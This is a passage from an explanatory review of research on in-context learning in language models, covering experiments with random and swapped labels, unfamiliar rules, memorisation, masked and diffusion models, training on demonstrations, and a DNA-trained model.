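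Finally, the rule would have to carry over to few-shot prompts. The topic model has something like a task gap but no distribution gap, because a document on a new topic has the same form as the training documents. Tracking word frequencies is also in-context learning only in the broad sense.

We don't yet know whether the same fading happens in language models. Shen and colleagues saw no clear decline in GPT-J, but they tested only that model, on one classification task, over part of its training. The theory also seems to imply that larger models are more likely to specialise and lose their general ability, because they can store more tasks, but in GPT-3 the benefit of demonstrations grew with model size. Perhaps the web contains far more tasks than even the largest of those models could store, or perhaps larger models use demonstrations mainly to pick out tasks they already know.

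## Do demonstrations teach a task or identify one?

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 90 per cent of the time after reading correct demonstrations. If the demonstrations only help it recognise the task, wrong labels should do little harm, because reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" still show that the task is to classify sentiment. If the model gets the rule entirely from the demonstrations, wrong labels should teach it the wrong rule. The table shows the percentage of reviews it would label correctly in each case.

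| Labels in the demonstrations | Pure task recognition | Pure task learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 90 |
| Random | 90 | 50 |
| All swapped | 90 | 10 |
| "Foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive" | 50 | 90 |

In the last row, a model that only recognises tasks can't tell which made-up word means "positive", so it has to guess.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves open whether demonstrations teach a task or identify one. It describes a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch, and suggests that GPT-3's place on it might vary from task to task. According to the paper, unscrambling words and defining made-up ones seem likely to be learned from scratch, while translation clearly has to come from pretraining.

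### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced their labels with random ones. They tested six language models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they tested the two largest models on only six datasets. They ran each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. In the direct method, the model predicts the label from the input. In the channel method, it predicts the input from each possible label, and the answer is the label that makes the input most probable.

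Random labels lowered most models' scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10 per cent.

Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, which does not have to produce a label. Scores also rose little beyond eight demonstrations. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to show the format and the possible answers, whereas learning how inputs relate to labels would take more.

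These results favour task recognition. Wies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their mathematical model, in which the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks.

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences. They varied the percentage s of correctly labelled demonstrations and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

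$$\text{accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

In the table above, pure recognition has a slope β₁ of 0 and pure learning has a slope of 0.8. Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope with the direct method was about 0.31, so replacing all correct labels with wrong ones would lower performance by about 31 points. The channel method gave flatter slopes, which may explain part of the disagreement with Min's group.

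The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The flattest slopes tended to come from tasks the models could barely do even with correct labels. A model that is already guessing can't get much worse, so including such tasks makes labels look less important than they are. The steepest slope came from a hate-speech dataset and may also be misleading. If most posts in a dataset aren't hateful, a model that repeats the most common label in the prompt will do well with correct labels and badly with swapped ones, without learning anything about hate speech.

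### Swapped and made-up labels in larger models

Swapped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule that a model could learn. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, swapped every label in prompts with 16 demonstrations of each class. Accuracy measured against the true labels changed little in small models and fell to about chance in the largest GPT-3 model. In text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, it fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. That model would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had followed the swapped labels as reliably as the correct ones.

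Wei and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 could discard what it had learned about the labels but couldn't replace it. Task recognition alone can't explain even this, because a model that only recognised the task would have kept its usual score.

OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so Google's PaLM gives better evidence about pretraining. Base PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent with swapped labels, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

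The researchers then used "foo" and "bar" as labels, which lowered small models' scores much more than large models' scores. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored about as well as guessing, and only the version with 540 billion did clearly better. Instruction tuning raised the smallest model's average with these labels by 9.6 points. It seems to make models better at learning a new labelling but also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar labels.

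*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but it didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. At least in classification, this is evidence against the idea that larger models gain more from demonstrations mainly because they can recognise more tasks from pretraining.

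The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. By combining models adaptively, the researchers got two small models to outperform one with more than twice as many weights. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar competition between counting and memorising circuits in their small networks.

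### What newer small models do

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swapping test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The table gives results, in per cent of true labels, for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, given eight demonstrations.

| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
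| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

This model ended up near chance on film reviews, much like GPT-3, which is over 20 times its size. On question pairs, demonstrations with every label wrong raised its accuracy by 31 points. It can't have learned the right answers from those labels. The demonstrations may instead have shown it what kind of comparison to make or corrected a bias towards one answer.

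Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't redefine labels for models of this size, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can do this, so the rate would be zero for any model.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite conclusion. Every model tested, including those with 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion weights, learned to follow swapped labels on passage-understanding tasks. So small models can learn swapped labels under some conditions. Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction, such as to classify a review as positive or negative, that contradicted the swapped examples. This may explain some of the difference. Results from models this small also may not apply to today's largest ones.

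### Rules that are unlikely to be in the training text

A model can still rely on a distinction it knows when the labels are swapped. Rong's sorting task, which labeled sports as "animals", was an early test of this. GPT-3 did almost perfectly on it, but in tests by Wei's group that also swapped labels, its performance only fell to chance. This may be because seeing that hockey resembles tennis is easier than matching one film review with another.

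Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested what happens when different parts of a task are new. They gave Llama 2 models reviews and news articles to classify. In one version, they replaced the answers with unrelated strings. The largest model started near chance but scored above 80 per cent once it had enough examples. In the other version, they kept the answers and used a fixed code to turn the inputs into gibberish. The model then did no better than chance, however many examples it had.

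Li and colleagues argue that the model can't be using a general learning method, because such a method should cope with both versions. This seems too strong. Someone who couldn't read English would also struggle to learn sentiment from a few dozen reviews, because most informative words would appear only once or twice. A simple statistical classifier that used word counts scored only about 50 per cent on the coded inputs, compared with 41 per cent for guessing. The model could therefore have learned a little more than it did. The comparison does show that the model needed its knowledge of the inputs to learn the new answers.

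Their own explanation is that models combine familiar tasks, as Hahn and Goyal proposed. For example, a model could judge the sentiment of a review and then translate its judgement into the new word. They report finding simple tasks that the models could combine this way.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built prompts from random tokens to avoid familiar inputs. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied repeated sequences almost perfectly but did much worse on other simple rules. In one test, each demonstration listed four random words and then repeated the one in a certain position. The table shows how often two models followed the rule with a new list.

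| Word to repeat | Pythia, 12 billion weights (%) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Picking one of the four words at random would be correct 25 per cent of the time. "Repeat the second word" is as simple to state as "repeat the last word", so a general method for working out rules should handle both. These models seem to learn some simple rules from examples far more easily than others. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works on any input.

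De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine formal tasks, with up to 100 examples in each prompt. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. When random words replaced the task description, accuracy started low but came close to that of ordinary prompts as examples were added, so the models must have been getting the task largely from the examples.

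But they didn't learn all the tasks well. The next table compares the models with the best of three traditional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The first column of scores shows the models' average with the prompt that gave the highest average.

| Question | Model average (%) | Best single model (%) | Best traditional method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
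| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Is this vending-machine balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |

De Wynter reports that traditional methods beat the models' average in half of the tasks. The paper gives the traditional methods' scores for five tasks, and they beat the average in three. But they had 2,000 training examples, while the prompts had at most 100, and the best single model beat them in four of the five. Better evidence of a weakness is that accuracy fell as test cases differed more from the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. The study left out reasoning models, which might have done better.

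Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, did include reasoning models. They drew random machines with three internal states. Each machine reads letters one at a time and outputs 0 or 1 after each, depending on its state. For example, if the rule is to output 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even, a short prompt might be

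```
a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a
```

and the answer is 1. The real prompts had 30 letters. A program that looked for earlier occurrences of the last three characters and predicted whatever usually followed them was right 91.1 per cent of the time. This is roughly what an induction circuit does, yet no language model matched it from examples alone. The best, a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights, scored 88.7 per cent. Size hardly mattered, since Llama 3 scored 87.5 per cent with 8 billion weights and 87.7 with about 70 billion.

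OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83.6 per cent, with or without instructions to reason step by step. When the prompt also explained that a three-state machine had produced the sequence, GPT-5 scored 96.7 per cent, about the same as an exhaustive search of all such machines. GPT-5 could work out the rule when given its type, but often failed to identify the type from the examples alone. A model can therefore fail at an unfamiliar task even when it is capable of learning the rule. The test covered only 30 machines, and newer models may do better.

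### Common words and memorised text

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) found that GPT-J did better at few-shot arithmetic when the numbers in a question were common in its training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the models were only recognising tasks. Niu and colleagues found that models were also worse at copying random sequences, which they could not have memorised, when the tokens were rarer. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between copying accuracy and a rough measure of rarity, based on the token's place in the vocabulary, was −0.76. Models may represent rare tokens less precisely, which would make both recognition and learning harder.

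Some apparent learning may also be recall of the test itself. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that demonstrations usually brought out more memorised training data than prompts without them. Most of this effect came from the inputs, even without their labels. When demonstrations improved performance, performance correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised text. The correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from recall, but it makes high scores on old public datasets weaker evidence of learning.

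### How one model could do both

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), Lin and Lee set out a theory in which recognition and learning are two parts of the same calculation. They imagine that pretraining tasks come in groups, and that tasks within a group are similar but not identical. In their model each task is a linear regression, described by a list of coefficients w, and an ideal predictor answers a query x with

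$$\hat y=\sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m^\top x$$

Here π̃ₘ is the probability of group m given the examples, and w̃ₘ is the best estimate of the coefficients if the task belongs to that group. Examples change both the probabilities, which is task recognition, and the estimates within the groups, which is task learning. Xie's theory of latent concepts includes only task recognition, because its list of concepts is fixed.

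The theory implies that error can rise before it falls, because a few examples may favour the wrong group and it can take many more to correct the estimate. In the earlier bag of coins, every coin landed heads with probability exactly 0.9 or 0.1, and a predictor that knew this did badly on a fair coin. Now suppose the coins in each group vary. In one group, a coin's heads probability p has a density proportional to p⁸, which gives an average of 0.9, and the other group is the mirror image. A fair coin is then possible but very unusual. The table gives an ideal predictor's expected loss on a fair coin, where the lowest possible loss is 1 bit.

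| Flips seen | Exact coins (bits) | Varied coins (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.01 |

The predictor never recovers with exact coins, but with varied coins it makes a similar mistake at first and then its estimate moves towards one half with more flips. GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA fell with one example and then rose with more. This could be the same pattern of error and recovery, though the prompt's unusual format may explain the scores just as well.

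The theory could also explain why wrong labels do little harm in some experiments and a lot in others. As in Xie's theory, the inputs may identify the right group even if the labels are wrong. As examples accumulate, the labels affect the estimate within the group more. In Krishna Kumar's sentiment tests, one swapped example lowered the Llama model's score by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

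The theory fits too many results. The predictor behaves as if it only recognises tasks when the groups are narrow, but learns new tasks easily when they are wide. Nobody knows how wide the groups are in ordinary text, or whether real tasks form groups at all. To test the theory on a language model, we would need an independent way to measure how far a task is from anything in the model's training data.

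### The experiment that is still missing

Most studies of unfamiliar rules argue that their tasks were absent from the training text without searching it. Li and colleagues call their altered tasks almost certainly new, and Niu and colleagues rely on random sequences being unlikely to appear in the text. Gupta and colleagues point out that there are only 78,786 machines of the kind they used, so they can't guarantee that the training text contains none of them. The case is stronger for the models trained on text from before 1931, because Python didn't exist then, but they solved only simple problems and some later text had got into their corpus. Experiments that test genomic models on rules about strings of bits avoid the problem because those models weren't trained on human text, but the results don't show what a language model learned from such text.

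A better test would use models of several sizes, such as the Pythia family, trained on the same public corpus. Researchers would choose a rule and search the whole corpus for it before testing whether the models could learn it from demonstrations. They would need to search for more than the exact prompt, because the same rule could appear in a table, code or a puzzle with different words.

They would also need to look for the parts of the rule, since a model might do a task like Rong's by combining familiar operations. The most informative comparison would therefore be between new rules with common parts and new rules with rare parts. If models of every size could learn only the first kind, that would suggest that they recombine familiar operations. If larger models increasingly learned the second kind too, and improved with more demonstrations, it would be much harder to argue that demonstrations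 only identify what a model already knows.

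## Does changing the training objective change in-context learning?

Changing the training objective is one way to test for a mismatch between next-token pretraining and few-shot prompting. If next-token prediction is a poor way to teach models to learn from examples, training them directly to do so should bring large gains, even on kinds of task left out of that training. Models trained with other objectives should be unable to use demonstrations if next-token prediction is necessary for that ability.

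### Models that fill in masked words

Masked language models, of which BERT is the best known, are trained on texts with some of the tokens hidden, and learn to predict those tokens from the words on both sides. Many researchers assumed that such models couldn't learn in context, partly because they aren't built to continue a text.

Samuel (2024) found a way to prompt a masked language model without further training in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*. He put a mask after the prompt and let the model fill it in. He then added a new mask after that token and repeated the process until the answer was complete.

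He compared DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-weight model that came out a month after GPT-3, with a 1.3-billion-weight version of GPT-3. Both models got the same prompts for every task except translation. The table gives average scores, with 4 to 64 demonstrations in the few-shot prompts.

| Tests | GPT-3, no demonstrations | GPT-3, few-shot | DeBERTa, no demonstrations | DeBERTa, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
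| Language understanding | 55.9 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| Factual and common-sense questions | 34.4 | 40.3 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 3.2 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 15.0 |

Demonstrations helped DeBERTa about as much as they helped GPT-3 on the first two groups, but less on translation. Samuel attributes the weak translation partly to DeBERTa's small, English-only corpus. DeBERTa was also much worse at recalling facts. He suggests that a masked model can often find a fact in the surrounding text during training, so it has less need to store the fact.

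These results are strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't require next-token prediction. They are much weaker evidence about which objective is better, because the two models differed in other ways. GPT-3's corpus was almost ten times the size of DeBERTa's, but DeBERTa was trained on its corpus dozens of times over and used more than three times as much computing. DeBERTa was also trained to predict only 15 per cent of the tokens it processed.

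Most of Samuel's tests involved familiar tasks, so DeBERTa may only have been recognising them. Xue, Li and Saha (2026) included less familiar tasks in *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*. They tested LLaDA-1.5, a masked diffusion model. This newer kind of masked model starts with an answer made entirely of masks and fills it in gradually. In one task, LLaDA-1.5 had to label the sentiment of film reviews with codes that only the demonstrations explained. Its accuracy rose from 14.0 per cent with one demonstration to 76.5 per cent with 16. On a task in an artificial language, accuracy rose from 0 to 98.8 per cent.

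A single demonstration can't show the codes for both sentiments, which explains part of the rise on film reviews. But a model that knew both codes and guessed between them would score only about 50 per cent. Xue and colleagues also told the diffusion models how many tokens each answer had. This may have raised the models' scores, but it doesn't explain the improvement, because the models had the same help at every number of demonstrations.

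The masked objective has no term for learning from examples either, but noticing a pattern in a list helps a model fill gaps, just as it helps predict the next token. So the masked results fit the view that in-context learning comes from predicting text from its context, whichever side the context is on. The exact form of the next-token loss doesn't seem critical, since models also kept most of their few-shot accuracy when the loss excluded tokens they could have copied.

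### A theory that covers both objectives

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token and masked prediction mathematically. In this framework, the objectives differ mainly in which examples a model can use to predict an answer. If a training sequence contains five examples of a task, a next-token model can use the first two to predict the third answer, while a masked model can use the other four.

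They imagine training on T tasks with N examples each and then testing with k demonstrations. For both objectives, they prove that the expected error exceeds that of the best available predictor by at most a constant times

$$T^{-1/s}+N^{-1/d}+k^{-1/d}+N^{-1}$$

Here, s measures how complex the range of tasks is, and d is the number of values in one example, counting inputs and outputs. If the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, both objectives have the same kind of extra term, which grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

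The two objectives may still perform differently despite having equal upper limits, and these limits are very loose. With 20 inputs and one output, halving the third term would take about two million (2²¹) times as many demonstrations. Real networks can learn a linear rule of that size from a few dozen demonstrations.

In experiments, a masked transformer nearly matched a GPT-2-style one at learning linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks from examples. But both models were trained entirely on demonstrations, as in the earlier regression studies, so the result doesn't show how masked and next-token prediction compare on ordinary text.

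### Training directly on demonstrations

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tried to add the training signal that next-token pretraining seems to lack. They further trained GPT-2 Large (770 million weights) on sequences each containing 17 examples from a single task. The loss counted only the last answer, so the other 16 examples served as demonstrations.

They divided 142 datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways. In the last four rows of the table, the test tasks were of a kind that training didn't include. Scores are averages of accuracy or F1 with 16 demonstrations. As before, the direct method predicts the label and the channel method predicts the input.

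| Training tasks → test tasks | Direct, before | Direct, after | Channel, before | Channel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → other classification | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Question answering → other question answering | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Other kinds → classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Other kinds → question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
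| Other kinds → whether one sentence implies another | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Other kinds → whether two sentences mean the same | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

The gains carry over to unseen kinds of task, but unevenly. With the direct method, the training clearly helped on only one of the four, but with the channel method it helped on all four, though only slightly on question answering.

Some of the improvement had nothing to do with demonstrations. Min and colleagues also trained a model on the same tasks one example at a time and tested it without demonstrations. When both training and test tasks were question answering, this model scored 45.7, almost the same as MetaICL's 46.0, so practice at answering questions was enough. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, it scored 40.7 against MetaICL's 49.0, so learning to use demonstrations probably did help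 there.

MetaICL also scored higher when its training tasks were more varied. With the direct method, it scored 45.6 after training on 13 varied datasets and 38.8 after training on 13 similar ones. Without any extra training, the model scored 38.2.

Ordinary pretraining of a larger model can bring similar gains. GPT-J, which is about eight times the size of GPT-2 Large and had no training on demonstrations, beat both versions of MetaICL in four of the seven splits. If next-token prediction were badly suited to producing in-context learning, we would expect direct training to have a much clearer advantage.

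### Arranging ordinary text to reward learning from context

Human-labelled datasets cover a narrow range of tasks, so other researchers have looked for training examples in ordinary text. In *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) assumed that many paragraphs contain a hidden task. For example, a paragraph in which colleagues praise a departing executive also expresses a sentiment.

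In "Pre-Training to Learn in Context", Gu et al. trained a small network on 37 labelled datasets to recognise when two passages share a task, then used it to search 80 million paragraphs for similar ones. They joined similar paragraphs into sequences and trained GPT-2 Large on a mix of these sequences and ordinary documents. The model still had to predict every token.

With four demonstrations, average accuracy on seven classification datasets rose from 55.2 to 64.4 per cent. Extra training on the same text in its original order raised it only to 57.2, so most of the gain came from how the text was arranged. Training on sequences of randomly chosen paragraphs gave 56.7, and training on paragraphs matched by their words gave 59.2.

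On 105 more varied tasks, which came with written instructions and two or three demonstrations, the average score for overlap with reference answers rose from 34.3 to 37.6; MetaICL scored 35.3. The rise was smaller than the gain on classification, but it is better evidence of a general improvement, because about 70 per cent of the classification gain over ordinary extra training came from three sets of film reviews.

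Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) made a simpler change in *In-context Pretraining*, placing related documents next to each other in the context window. Developers usually fill the window with unrelated documents, so earlier documents don't help a model predict later ones. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch on each arrangement, using the same 306 billion tokens and number of training steps.

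With 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose on all seven classification datasets, and the average increased from 66.0 to 71.3 per cent. The benefit extended to other uses of context, such as answering questions that require combining facts from several documents, where the share of exact answers rose from 10.5 to 21.9 per cent.

The new arrangement didn't help the model answer questions from memory. On one set of factual questions, accuracy stayed at 17.0 per cent without documents but rose from 28.5 to 32.2 per cent when Shi and colleagues supplied relevant ones. On a second set, accuracy from memory fell slightly. The model seems to have become better at using context without learning more facts.

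### A new ability or a familiar format?

A model can score higher on few-shot prompts without getting better at learning from examples. It might just learn the prompt's layout, or that its answer should be one of the labels in the prompt.

There is good evidence that this explains part of MetaICL's gain. In a comparison on 12 tasks, the original GPT-2 scored 34.5 with the direct method and MetaICL scored 40.4. When Min and colleagues explained the task more clearly by adding written instructions to the prompts, the original model scored 45.2, a larger gain than 30,000 steps of training on demonstrations had produced.

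Gu and colleagues also found that most of the tasks on which MetaICL beat their model had the answers "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". MetaICL did much worse when these were replaced with synonyms it hadn't been trained to answer with, such as "Correct" and "Wrong". This fits the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that MetaICL relied heavily on the format of demonstrations.

Gu and colleagues tested whether their model had only learned a format by training versions on sequences with exactly 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. Each version did about as well with other numbers of demonstrations as a model trained on a mixture. This rules out the possibility that the models were relying on one particular number of demonstrations, but they could still have learned the more general habit of treating a prompt as a series of similar items.

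The related-document results are harder to explain this way. Neighbouring web pages on the same subject don't look much like a list of reviews and labels, yet training on them improved few-shot classification. It also helped models follow a supplied passage that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining, raising accuracy on a test of this from 39.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Gu's and Shi's groups kept the next-token loss and changed the text it applied to. Their gains therefore suggest that the usual arrangement of training text gives models less practice at using context than it could, not that next-token prediction is the wrong objective. This lends some support to the distribution gap, but the gap seems moderate, since models trained on ordinary text already had much of the ability.

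### The comparison that is missing

The most informative experiment would train models on the same text with the same amount of computing and change only the objective. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) comes close by comparing LLaDA, an earlier version of the model in Xue's tests, with next-token models trained on the same data. At a billion weights, the models also had the same architecture and other settings. As the amount of computing increased, LLaDA matched the next-token models' overall performance on six tasks. But overall performance also depends on knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much each model gained from demonstrations.

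In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of masked and next-token models with 17 million to 1 billion weights on up to 2 trillion tokens. The masked models were better at classification and retrieval, and the next-token models were better at generating text. Since the models and their training data are public, other researchers could test them on few-shot prompts with fairly little compute.

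Even these pairs differ in more than their objective. The masked models use text on both sides of a missing token, while the next-token models use only the text before it. For most of training, the masked models also predicted only 30 per cent of the tokens, so the same text gave them fewer predictions to learn from. Matching models by their loss wouldn't solve the problem, because diffusion models minimise a bound on the quantity that next-token models minimise directly.

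The result could also depend on when training stops. In a small experiment on 50 million tokens of children's stories, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) found that the next-token model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the masked one was still improving at step 20,000. At a larger scale, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) similarly found that next-token models do better at first, but masked diffusion models overtake them when data are scarce and there is enough compute to train on the same text many times.

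A fair test would therefore compare pairs of models at several combinations of data and compute. For each pair, researchers would measure how much accuracy rises between no demonstrations and many, both on familiar tasks and on tasks with invented labels. They could also train a third model with the next-token loss on text that groups related documents together, to compare the effect of the objective with the effect of how the text is arranged.

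## Does it need human language or a transformer?

Most of the models discussed so far were transformers, and the language models among them learned from human text. In-context learning could depend on the architecture or on the text. If it comes from features of language, such as parallel structures or the clustering of rare words, a model trained on data without those features should lack it. If it comes from prediction in general, it should appear wherever earlier symbols in the data help predict later ones, in any architecture that can get close to the minimum loss.

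### A model trained on DNA

Breslow and colleagues tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. The DNA alphabet has only four letters, A, C, G and T. The largest Evo2 model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. They compared Evo2 with Qwen3 base models, which were trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. The largest models they tested from the two families took similar amounts of computing to train.

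A DNA model can't name capitals or label film reviews, so the tasks had to make sense in both alphabets. Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules that each turn one string of eight bits into another. Thirty were simple operations, such as reversing the string, flipping every bit or filling the string with its last bit. The other 70 combined two of these. In each prompt, randomly chosen letters or digits stood for 0, for 1 and for the break between examples. If A is 0, C is 1 and G is the break, then this demonstration flips every bit of 01011100:

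```
ACACCCAACACAAACCG
```

Nothing marks where the input ends and the output begins. The table gives the percentage of new strings that the models transformed correctly, averaged over all the rules. The standard errors are about 2 to 4 points.

| Model (weights) | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
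| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| Evo2, 1 billion | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

In both families, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Each doubling of the examples added an average of 3.7 points for the largest Evo2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3. The fit is loose, since the first doubling added only 0.5 points for that Evo2 model and the last added 6.6.

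A model can get some of this accuracy without learning the rule. About a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones, because many of the rules produce such strings, so a model could do fairly well by guessing one of them. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that ignores the query and gives the most common output in the prompt. This baseline doesn't improve with more examples. The Evo2 models started below it. The largest was significantly above it from 16 examples, the middle one from 32 and the smallest from 64. Most Qwen3 models were consistently above it only at 128.

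The baseline always fails on rules such as flipping every bit. Each input has a different output, and the query is never one of the examples, so the right answer can't be among the outputs in the prompt. With 128 examples, the largest Evo2 model flipped the bits correctly in five of eight trials, which is good evidence that it had learned a rule from the prompt.

The best models were still far from learning all the rules well. A prompt with 128 examples contains half of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, but the models got most of the remaining strings wrong. They did worse when the answer depended on more of the input. Evo2's accuracy was above 40 per cent with four relevant bits and about 20 per cent with eight.

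### What the DNA result rules out

Evo2's higher scores don't show that DNA is better training data than text, because the encoding was unfamiliar to Qwen3. Qwen3 rarely sees long sequences of the same few digits, whereas Evo2's training data was all long sequences of the same few letters. Qwen3-14B could copy the input in only one of eight trials, but Qwen3 base models learn to copy easily when the prompt has arrows and line breaks. Writing the strings as ordinary zeros and ones also raised Qwen3's accuracy greatly, probably because its training text included similar puzzles. Breslow and colleagues present their result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, and leave open which model family is better at it.

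They also tried a more natural task for a DNA model. Evo2 had to decide whether 251 letters of human DNA were a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. The labels were random strings of letters, so the model could learn their meaning only from the prompt. Accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent with one example to 63.6 with 16 and 68.6 with 256, where guessing would score 50. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples reduced accuracy to 50.2 per cent. So Evo2 was using the pairing of sequences with labels, which had mattered much less in many of the tests on language models.

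These results show that in-context learning doesn't require training on human language, but the structure of the data may still matter, because DNA also has repeats and recurring motifs. Two copies of a sequence with small differences are much like two phrases that follow the same template, and other researchers have found that genomic models copy earlier parts of their input. Breslow and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so they can't tell which features of DNA mattered, and they accept that language and DNA may share the features that produce in-context learning.

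One difference between the families suggests that training data does affect what a model can learn from a prompt. Qwen3 was better at some rules that shift the string by one place. Breslow and colleagues point out that shifts are extremely rare in DNA because moving a gene's letters by one place can ruin the protein it encodes. This is weak evidence, however, because each rule had only eight trials.

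### A model trained on no natural data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained without any natural data. Training starts with two small transformers with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs the programs, and the other transformer, the learner, is trained to predict the next token in their output.

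The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random numbers are hard to predict and teach nothing. The researchers instead used

$$r=\left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y),\;P\odot\delta\theta\right\rangle\right|$$

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on a program's output y, and δθ is the change in the learner's weights over the second half of training so far. The factor P scales each weight as the training algorithm does. The reward is near zero if the learner has already mastered the sequence, because the gradient is tiny. It is also small for noise, whose gradient points in no consistent direction. It is large if training on the sequence would move the weights along the same line as δθ.

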